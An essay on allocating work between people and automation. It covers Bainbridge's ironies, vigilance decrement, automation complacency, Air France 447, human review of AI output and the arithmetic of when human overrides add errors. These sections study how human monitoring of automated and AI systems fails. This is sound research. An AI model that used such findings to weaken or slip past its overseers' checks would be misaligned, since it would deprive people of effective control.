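Fitts and colleagues had found a case where new equipment changed the jobs of both controllers and their assistants, although no task had moved from a person to a machine. Controllers kept track of flights on boards, and most centres had installed a new type on which the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistants could no longer help with much of the work, and they learned little of the controller's job by sitting beside him. The aviation authority faced the prospect of opening special schools to teach what assistants had previously learned for free by watching.

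Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can get along together, instead of who does what. For the controller, this might mean a display of the machine's predicted route for each aircraft, so that she can see at once that the route doesn't account for the storm. That would be a real improvement, but someone would still have to decide whether she or the machine sends the instruction to turn before the system could work. Dekker and Woods seem right that designers cannot predict from the list what job it will create, but a designer who stopped asking who does what would still be dividing the tasks, without thinking about how.

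De Winter and Dodou give the most thorough defence of the list. They argue that it is a scientific theory of how designers have allocated functions, and was never meant as a procedure for allocating them. They judge it by six of psychologists' standards for theories, including simplicity, plausibility and how well it generalizes. It does well on simplicity because anyone can understand it in a minute, while many of its rivals need elaborate calculations even for simple tasks. They also think it fits the facts, because machines have mostly taken over routine work, while people still plan, diagnose and improvise.

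The trouble with this last argument is that a cruder theory fits the same facts. Engineers may have automated routine work because it was the only work they knew how to automate, without comparing anybody's abilities. And even if designers did follow the list, that would not show that they were right to. The defence is more convincing about the report than about the list. As de Winter and Dodou point out, Fitts and colleagues had already warned about skills that fade, about monitors who cannot take over in time and about the need to keep people active, decades before critics used these problems against them.

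No agreed method has replaced the list. Consultants who wrote an allocation method for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the allocation of control functions "an intractable problem" that gets worse as systems become more complex. In 1997, specialists debated the motion that nobody can ever allocate functions rationally. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarizes the arguments. David Woods spoke against the motion, though speakers in a formal debate do not always choose their side. Five years later, he and Dekker rejected the traditional question. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, still saw little progress after more than sixty years. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) draws on the more modest idea of comparing what several possible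 allocations would gain and lose, including the quality of the resulting jobs. Such a comparison would at least have exposed the fault in the controller's job before anyone built the system.

### Leftovers and partners

Many designers take the leftover approach, automating whatever they can and leaving people the rest, without comparing how well each would do a task. If a machine can do a task but a person does it better, this approach still gives it to the machine, whereas the list gives it to the person. An employer may have good reasons for this, since the machine may do the work much more cheaply and only slightly worse. But the remaining tasks have nothing in common except that nobody has managed to automate them, and they may not suit the same person or even fill a working day.

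Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that this approach also contradicts itself. Designers automate tasks because they think people are unreliable, but they still rely on operators to handle whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. This tends to be the abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job.

Traces of the leftover approach survive in current methods. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, from the Idaho National Laboratory, describes a method in which designers first ask whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. They divide the tasks between people and machines only if either answer is no. This is milder than the pure leftover approach, because designers still divide the tasks when complete automation is achievable but not mandatory. Even so, they start from a system without people and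 then look for reasons to add them.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, described the result of the leftover approach long before it had a name. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he wrote that the operator of an older system supplied the direction and purpose, and the machine extended his arm or eye. A crane is a simple example. But in some large computer systems, he thought, the people who remained were "there more to help than to be helped", and mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines", and noted that people had set out to make them fully automatic but had fallen short. He was probably thinking of SAGE, the American air-defence network, whose name stood for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment.

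Licklider hoped for a third arrangement, a close partnership that he called symbiosis after the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He came to the idea partly by recording how he spent his working hours in 1957. He was the only subject, and he hoped he was not typical. About 85 per cent of the time he had regarded as thinking went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the figures into a common form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that he often chose problems because the clerical work looked manageable.

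In Licklider's partnership, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would calculate, plot, search and test. The person would not have to specify everything in advance, because the two would work through the problem together, and the computer might reveal a flaw in the reasoning. This division of abilities looks much like the 1951 list, with fast, accurate machines and flexible people. But Licklider starts with work that a person wants to do and asks which parts slow that person down, rather than starting with the machine and asking where it still needs a person.

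Licklider's partnership still gave people some leftover tasks. They would handle very rare situations and step in when the computer had no routine for a case, as Bainbridge's operators do. Licklider also did not expect the arrangement to be permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking one day. He guessed that the partnership might last fifteen years, but added that it could be ten or five hundred.

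In Licklider's partnership, the person sets the goals because Licklider was thinking of scientists like himself, who choose their own problems. A benefits clerk could work just as easily with the same computer and still get every goal from the department.

### Ten levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied robots that a person on a ship directs to search the seabed or recover objects. A robot on a long cable or a slow sound link cannot wait for instructions about every movement, so its designer has to decide how much to leave to the computer. Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possibilities in ten levels, each describing what the person and the computer do in making one decision. Other engineers soon applied the levels to aircraft, power stations and cars. The table applies them to two aircraft that are about to come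 too close.

| Level | What the computer does | The controller's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only carries out the instruction she has worked out | Decider |
| 2 | Lists possible instructions | Decider |
| 3 | Lists them and suggests one | Decider |
| 4 | Picks one, which she may or may not use | Decider |
| 5 | Picks one and sends it if she approves | Decider, with only a yes or a no |
| 6 | Picks one and tells her early enough to stop it | Supervisor |
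| 7 | Sends it and always tells her afterwards | Supervisor of later decisions only |
| 8 | Sends it and tells her if she asks | Bystander unless she asks |
| 9 | Sends it and determines whether to tell her | Bystander |
| 10 | Determines whether to act and whether to tell her | Bystander |

Between levels 5 and 6, the controller changes from a decision-maker "in the loop" to a supervisor "on the loop." Her part in the decision has already shrunk by then. She can still compare alternatives at level 3, but at level 4 she sees only the computer's choice. To reject it sensibly, she has to think of a better one herself while the two aircraft approach each other.

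She becomes a bystander more gradually. At level 7 she can no longer affect the current instruction, but she is told about it every time and can switch the system off before the next one. At level 8 she is told only if she asks, so she has to suspect something first. At level 9 even her suspicions depend on what the computer has reported, so she cannot really supervise it even over a whole shift.

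The ten levels combine several things in a single scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in who proposes an action, levels 5 and 6 in whose permission it needs, and levels 7 to 10 mostly in what the person finds out. These can vary separately. A computer could send instructions without permission and give the controller a full explanation of each one, or it could wait for her approval and give her almost no information. She might well do more good in the first system, even though she has more formal authority in the second.

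The levels do not describe a whole job either. A controller may make every decision about routes while a computer gathers all the radar data. In 2000, Sheridan and two other researchers proposed separate ratings for how far a system automates gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models describe how operators behave in complex systems, and want researchers to consider teamwork and trust as well. The levels also leave out how much time the person has. The benefits clerk works at level 5, but with one minute for each file he can stop a decision only when something in it is plainly wrong, which is roughly what a supervisor does at level 6.

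### High automation with high control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has a more basic objection to the ten levels, which imply that more automation must leave people with less control. He thinks designers who accept this give up too early. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and urges designers to aim for high levels of both. A digital camera sets the exposure, finds the focus and steadies the image, while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment. She has more control over the picture than if she had missed the moment while adjusting the dials herself. Shneiderman expects such designs to improve people's performance and preserve their skill and sense of responsibility. He makes exceptions for devices such as airbags, which have to act faster than anyone can decide.

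Shneiderman is right that a machine can do more work without having more authority. A designer could, for example, give an air traffic controller a program that works out a dozen safe ways to separate two aircraft, shows how each would affect the rest of the traffic, and sends the one she picks or redraws. This takes a great deal of automation, but the controller still decides, so the system is only at level 2 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The scale therefore measures how much authority the machine has and is a poor guide to how much work it does.

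But the camera combines high automation with high control only because it and the photographer make different decisions. If it focuses on the fence instead of the child behind it, she can either accept that focus or change it, so she gains control over that decision only by taking some from the camera. The same happens when a driver and a computer steer a car together. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether this is better than having one of them steer at a time. Sharing the wheel keeps the driver involved, but when the driver pulls left and the computer pulls right, the car can go only one way. Giving both the person and the machine high control therefore depends on dividing the decisions well, which is the old problem of function allocation. Shneiderman could accept this and answer that designers will look harder for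 a good division once they stop assuming that automation must reduce people's control.

Even a well-designed division of tasks must leave people enough time to act. Fitts and colleagues cite flight tests in which pilots wore blindfolds until they lost their bearings, then saw their instruments and had to level the aircraft. They took about a second and a half on average just to begin moving the controls. A photographer can usually retake a picture, but an air traffic controller may not get a second chance. She has to notice a conflict, choose an instruction and say it, and then the pilot has to respond. If the aircraft will meet before then, she can control them only through rules she set earlier, which may not fit the situation.

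## Whether people can keep effective watch over reliable machines

A supervisor with time to act still has to notice that something is wrong. During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple test of how well people keep watch.

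### Mackworth's clock

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white face, one step each second. It skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, and the person watching had to report each jump. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, people who watched for two hours missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, then got slightly worse. Psychologists call this decline in performance the vigilance decrement. Other people watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and watched again, and the rest restored their performance completely.

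Knowing that the task mattered did not help. Mackworth told one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but they detected no more than before. Another group improved sharply when a telephone message urged them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, attributes this improvement to the interruption rather than the encouragement. It also reports that telling people how well they were doing helped.

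Mackworth's subjects still reported nearly three in four of the clock's jumps after two hours, so they had not lost the ability to watch. But missing a quarter of the submarines would be serious for a navy. The clock is also an imperfect model of a control room. Its jumps had no consequences for the subjects, who may have tried less hard than a pilot watching his own aircraft. However, the jumps came every couple of minutes, whereas the automatic controls of a chemical plant may fail once in several months.

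Researchers disagree about what declines during a watch. In signal detection theory, a watcher reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well he can tell signals from other events. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals he reports, F is the share of other events he wrongly reports, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose a watcher starts with an H of 84 per cent and an F of 5 per cent, so his d′ is about 2.6. An hour later, his H is only 74 per cent. If his F has fallen to about 2 per cent, his d′ is still about 2.6 and he has only become more reluctant to report. If his F is still 5 per cent, his d′ has dropped to about 2.3 and he has become worse at telling signals from other events.

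A watcher who is reluctant to report signals may be behaving sensibly, because he has learned that they are rare. The National Academies' chapter concludes that this often causes the decrement, and that sensitivity itself falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as picking faint signals out of a fast stream. The 2025 review mentions that people may also look away or daydream. They then make fewer correct reports and fewer false ones, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of greater reluctance and lower sensitivity.

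The decline also depends on the task. People detect fewer signals when the harmless events around them come faster, so anyone approving a rapid stream of actions by AI agents may miss more of the harmful ones. But in experiments by the psychologist Jack Adams and his colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed a good many signals throughout. Other researchers found no decline in tasks that people had practised until they were automatic. Half an hour is therefore a useful warning for designers, but it is not a fixed limit on how long people can keep watch without declining.

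### Why a steady machine gets less attention

People with other work to do may check a machine too little because it usually works. Psychologists call this automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a computer flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction that the routine missed. The routine handled a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent, and alternated between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

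After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught roughly a third of its failures, while people whose routine varied caught about four-fifths. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very well at every level of reliability. So they could see the failures, but they looked elsewhere when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should not call operators complacent until they have worked out how often a sensible person would check the machine. If an automated routine handles seven of every eight malfunctions and the steering needs constant correction, an operator may be right to watch mostly the steering. This objection is fair to operators, but it doesn't help a designer who was relying on them to catch the eighth malfunction.

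In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They linked it to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. This bias leads people to overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it, or to act on the machine's advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent it either.

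Greater reliability seems to make watching even harder. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A system can become safer even when its supervisor catches a smaller share of the errors. If a machine makes ten errors in a thousand decisions and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of them, two get through. If a better machine makes one error in a thousand and she catches only 30 per cent, 0.7 get through on average. The improvement comes from the machine, and the supervisor cannot be relied on to catch most of the remaining errors.

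### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge used findings like Mackworth's in an argument about design. Her argument starts from the contradiction in the leftover approach. Designers who regard people as the source of error, as Ellul's technician does, still rely on them when the automatic controls fail.

Taking over requires practice that the operator no longer gets. When an experienced operator changes a reactor's temperature by hand, she makes a few well-timed adjustments and the temperature settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and sends it swinging around the target. Such skills fade, so after years of watching, the night operator at the chemical plant may handle the valve like a beginner. She cannot easily tell whether a swinging temperature comes from the fault or from her own corrections. She also takes over just when the plant is behaving strangely and needs better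 control than usual.

A supervisor's knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember what they use. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching cannot replace that. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, and that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later supervisors would never have acquired.

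The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who starts paying attention only when an alarm sounds has had no such preparation.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, reports an experiment in which people made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that chose or recommended routes. The level of automation ranged from manual control to full automation. When the program failed, people had to decide alone. Those who had lost track of the situation took longer, and this loss of awareness was greater under full automation than when people had shared in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that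 people had gone from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer. If so, a supervisor can watch the right screen and still not understand what she sees. However, the experiment measured slower decisions in a laboratory, and it cannot show how often people fail when they take over from machines in real work.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, but his figures don't support a claim that strong. Her conclusion that an automatic alarm must do the basic watching doesn't depend on it. That conclusion raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they will look at the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

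Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is serious. If a cooling pipe at the chemical plant slowly clogs, the computer opens the valve a little more each hour and the temperature stays steady. The operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the reactor starts to heat up. If she had been working the valve by hand, she would probably have noticed that she had to keep opening it further. Bainbridge wanted the computer to report such unusual movements, and automatic systems to fail obviously rather than gradually.

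She goes further and calls the monitor's task impossible. A computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear why that judgement should prevail if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate. But checking a decision can be much easier than making it. A driver who cannot calculate the fastest route across a city can still see that the computer's route uses a closed bridge. The argument is strongest where no such test exists and the checker has to repeat the judgement that the machine was bought to replace.

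Bainbridge's last irony is that the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on operator training, because they give their operators the least practice. Employers are likely to find this hard to accept, since they bought the systems partly to save on skilled labour. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much their skill mattered to them, and it also gave them the practice they no longer got from their job.

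### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain had left the cockpit for his rest period a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were at the controls.

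The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Valid airspeed readings had returned within about a minute of the first fault. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not work out what was wrong either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

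The crew knew immediately that the autopilot was off, because an alarm sounded, but they failed at taking over. Their failure therefore differed from that of Mackworth's subjects, who missed signals. Neither co-pilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Airline pilots rarely fly by hand at that height, so they had not learned these skills on the job either. Bainbridge had described a very similar problem 26 years earlier.

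Lack of practice does not fully explain the loss of Air France 447. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators' finding that "inappropriate control inputs" destabilized the flight path, a mistake pilots can also make in aircraft without automation. The design made recovery harder, because the computer treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The BEA also examined more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings at cruising height, and those crews had kept control. Crews could therefore take over, but less reliably than the airline and the manufacturer had assumed.

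### Checking what AI produces

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails. In error detection, she identifies bad results and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she and the system do better together than either would alone. She can miss errors or introduce new ones by changing correct answers.

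Most people who check the work of AI tools are trying to detect errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a chatbot. All had taken a course in using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for their diagnoses, against 85 per cent for those who saw only correct advice. Part of this gap reflects the help that correct advice gave the second group, rather than harm from the errors. But doctors who had caught every error by their own reasoning would not have done so much worse.

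Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. People who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to mark them. Their position resembles that of the benefits clerk whose manager queries every departure from the computer's answer, since disagreeing means a little extra work for both. People sceptical of AI also caught more errors than people enthusiastic about it.

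Other arrangements have worked well. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues compared the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with a system in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. In the 2025 results, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. Results published in 2026 showed no more cancers appearing between screenings among the women screened with AI than among the others, which suggests that the reduced reading did not lead radiologists to miss more dangerous tumours.

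The trial compared two ways of organizing a clinic and did not measure how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught. Still, the radiologists had a better job than most checkers. They examined the images themselves, used a skill they practised every day, and spent more of their effort where the risk was highest. The 12 people who checked an AI's marking of student tests at 15 seconds an answer had only the first of these advantages, since they could see the original answers.

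In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it. As AI systems improve, fewer people will be more accurate than the AI they work with.

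### When the machine does the watching

Fitts and his colleagues had wanted machines to monitor people, not the other way round. Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, called this a "disturbing notion" that had since become a cornerstone of system design. A common example is the system that warns pilots to pull up when they are flying towards the ground. While the pilot flies the aircraft, the system monitors for an event that most pilots will never experience.

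This can restore the active role that supervision takes away. A pilot who flies an approach by hand with such a system running keeps her skill and knows where the aircraft is. Being checked does not in itself make her subordinate, just as a novelist is not subordinate to an editor who corrects her spelling. Much depends on what the machine checks and who receives the results. Bainbridge preferred machines to check the effects of an action rather than its steps, except where the order of the steps matters, because people can then reach the result in their own way. She also mentions a proposal for computers to track operators' eye movements to check that they were scanning their instruments properly. The cameras in the delivery van Cory Doctorow describes do much the same, and report to the employer.

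In some partly automated cars, the car steers while the driver watches the road and a camera tracks the driver's eyes. Such cameras may well prevent crashes. But the driver still has the passive job of watching and is now monitored too, so this is not the reversal that Fitts proposed. That reversal can raise people's standing only if they do something besides watch.

Machines that do the monitoring can also make people complacent. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry warned in 1980 that pilots might come to rely on an altitude alert, meant as a backup, as their main reminder to level off. If the alert then failed, nobody would be tracking the altitude.

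### Remedies and their side effects

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use "irony" in Bainbridge's sense, to mean a solution that makes the problem larger. They apply the idea to the remedies specialists usually recommend, including training, procedures and more automation. The same question can usefully be asked of each remedy for poor watching, namely whether it makes the problem larger.

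The evidence is clearest for rest. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, the 2025 review describes an experiment in which pausing for 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Rotating watchers should therefore keep them alert, though it suits baggage screening, where each bag is a separate case, much better than it suits a reactor or an air traffic sector. An operator who needs up to half an hour to get a feel for the plant would have to hand over just as she had acquired it. In such jobs, the incoming and outgoing watchers need to overlap, which costs more.

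Giving the supervisor active work helps, but the kind of work matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people control a simulation at various levels of automation, and made the automation fail several times. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. When it failed, however, they recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. A company that judges the system only by normal operation will therefore choose an arrangement that makes failures harder to recover from.

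One possible remedy is adaptive automation, in which control of a task passes back and forth between person and machine. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes it as a proposal for keeping the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Parasuraman and two other researchers tested a simple version in 1996. Midway through an experiment much like the one on complacency, they gave the engine-gauge task back to some participants for ten minutes. After the task was automated again, those participants caught more of the automatic routine's failures than people who had never had the task back. The result is encouraging because the intervention took only ten minutes, but a laboratory session can't show whether the effect would last through a working week.

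Planted test cases can help when real errors or threats are rare. At many airports, software inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and then tells the screener whether she found them. According to the National Academies' chapter, people are better at detecting signals when signals are frequent, and those who train with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become rare. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. A planted case avoids this if the software reveals and removes it before anyone acts on it. An employer could plant wrong answers among the AI output that a clerk reviews, provided that the clerk also had time to find them. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and an employer can plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of.

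To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator sessions where that was impractical. She thought simple simulators could teach how a plant behaves, but only realistic ones could teach fast reactions, and none could reproduce an unknown fault. She therefore wanted operators to practise general strategies for working out what is wrong. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

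Stephen Casner and colleagues found support for this emphasis in 2014, when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognizing instrument failures. This qualifies Bainbridge's account of manual skill, at least for pilots who learned to fly by hand, and suggests that practising these mental tasks without the computer may be more useful than practising hand-flying. The conflicting studies of endoscopists also leave open how quickly a practised skill fades.

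### Human limits and badly designed jobs

In 1943, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why pilots of certain American warplanes kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The fault was in the cockpit, though the air force had called it pilot error. Roscoe recounts that the two controls were side by side and nearly identical. On the C-47, they were farther apart and worked differently, and pilots never made the mistake. Chapanis had a small rubber wheel fixed to one control and a wedge to the other, and the accidents stopped.

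The case suggests testing other failures by changing the job, keeping the same people, and seeing whether they still fail. By this test, much poor supervision comes from the job. The flight-simulator participants overlooked failures when they had other tasks but caught them when they had none. People accepted wrong suggestions more often when rejecting one meant extra work. The Air France co-pilots lacked practice that their airline could have given them, and they faced a stall warning that stopped when it should have continued.

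Other failures would occur however the job was designed. People's attention to rare events weakens without rest, they need time to understand a situation they have not been following, and they cannot check thousands of fast calculations one by one. Practice and better displays can ease these limits but not remove them. Designers can still choose to allow for them, since psychologists have known about most of them for decades. A carmaker that lets a driver do nothing for an hour and then gives her two seconds to take over is relying on an ability it has good reason to think she lacks.

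Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

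## Whether the human supervisor should be able to overrule the machine

Engineers who build an automatic shutdown have to decide whether the operator may override it, because a shutdown that acts within seconds does little good if a frightened operator can cancel it a moment later. Andrew Ure wanted to take power from skilled workers because they could stop the mill. People who now argue for limiting a supervisor's authority appeal to accuracy instead. They argue that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person and that the person often overrules it when it is right, so results would improve if nobody could overrule it.

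This argument needs evidence about how people use an override, not just evidence that the machine is more accurate. A pilot who flies less precisely than the autopilot can still make a flight safer if she takes over only when the autopilot is wrong.

### Formulas and broken legs

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the first substantial evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in his head. In statistical prediction, a clerk enters them into a formula, which can be calculated without a computer. In one study Meehl reviewed, counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students. The formula used only each student's school rank and aptitude test score. The counsellors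 had both figures, further test results and an interview, but did no better than the formula.

Meehl found about twenty such comparisons, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with showing, against many objections, that the choice between the two methods was a real problem that needed study. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5 per cent of 136 later studies favoured the clinician. But the two methods did about equally well in nearly half of those studies, which is a good reason to use the cheaper method but does not show that the expert does harm.

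Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose it gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it. The exception is narrow because it requires a plain fact that has an almost certain effect and that the formula could not have included. An impression that the professor has seemed tired lately would not qualify.

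Experts tend to see too many exceptions to a formula. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians saw a formula's prediction and could depart from it. The clinicians generally did worse than the formula alone, because they changed more right predictions than wrong ones. Dawes and his colleagues thought that clinicians might do better than the formula if they departed from it less often, but nobody had tested this properly.

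Some people make better decisions when they can overrule the machine. In 2023, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation about releasing defendants before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but the other 10 per cent did better. A ban on overruling would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges. A court could in principle give the power only to judges who use it well, though it would need many cases to identify them.

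### Drivers as drunk robots

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) took the accuracy argument further. They thought that cars needing human supervision would be dangerous in the hands of ordinary drivers, so they treated the choice as one between human driving and full automation. They argued that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as the cars are less safe than human drivers, but that once the cars pose less risk to third parties, such as pedestrians, the law should forbid people to drive. A human driver would then be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. No manufacturer would be allowed to sell such a robot, and they saw no reason to accept the same risk from a person.

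Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, had reached a similar conclusion by comparing human driving to drunk driving, and automated cars to compulsory vaccination. They defended a ban on making, selling and buying new human-driven cars. Owners could keep their existing cars until they wore out, so this ban would cost them less than an immediate ban on driving.

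The condition these arguments depend on now exists in some cities. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The taxis had about four-fifths fewer crashes involving injury than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. The figure covers only the places and weather in which Waymo chose to operate, so it does not yet support banning human driving everywhere.

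Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers would not settle whether passengers should be able to override them. Sparrow and Howard compare a person who drives all the time with a machine that drives all the time, but a passenger with an override would intervene only occasionally. Those interventions could make the car safer or more dangerous, and we cannot determine which from the average safety of human and machine drivers. Being able to steer the car is also different from being able to stop it. Waymo's passengers can ask the car to pull over, and the car then finds a place to do so. The risk to third parties is a good reason to remove the steering wheel but a weak reason to remove the pull-over button.

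### The override calculation

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A supervisor reviews every decision, corrects a share h of the errors, and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct decisions. For each decision, she removes h × e errors on average and adds f × (1 − e). Overriding therefore reduces errors only if h × e is greater than f × (1 − e).

In 100,000 cases, a machine that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time makes 100 errors and 99,900 correct decisions. A supervisor who catches half of the errors corrects 50. If she also overrides 1 per cent of the correct decisions, she adds 999 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 1,049. The table shows what the same supervisor would achieve with less accurate machines.

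| Machine's error rate | Errors without her | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 950 | 3,450 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,980 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 | 999 | 1,049 |

The reviewer starts to do harm when the machine's error rate falls just below 2 per cent, although she works as well as before. A company that kept its reviewers while its software improved could pass this point without noticing.

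However, some errors do more harm than others. With the most accurate machine in the table, she adds about 20 errors for each one she corrects, so her oversight is worthwhile only if an uncaught error does at least about 20 times as much harm as a wrongful override. Many jobs easily meet this condition. A pilot who needlessly breaks off an automatic landing wastes some fuel and 15 minutes, but letting the aircraft land on an occupied runway may kill hundreds of people. A bank that checks card payments may not meet it, because blocking a payment can drive away a customer, while a missed fraud is often small.

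Designers can reduce the harm from a mistaken override by limiting what the supervisor may do. If she can only send a doubtful case to a colleague, most of her 999 mistakes waste a few minutes each. Stopping the machine is often safer than replacing its decision, though an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

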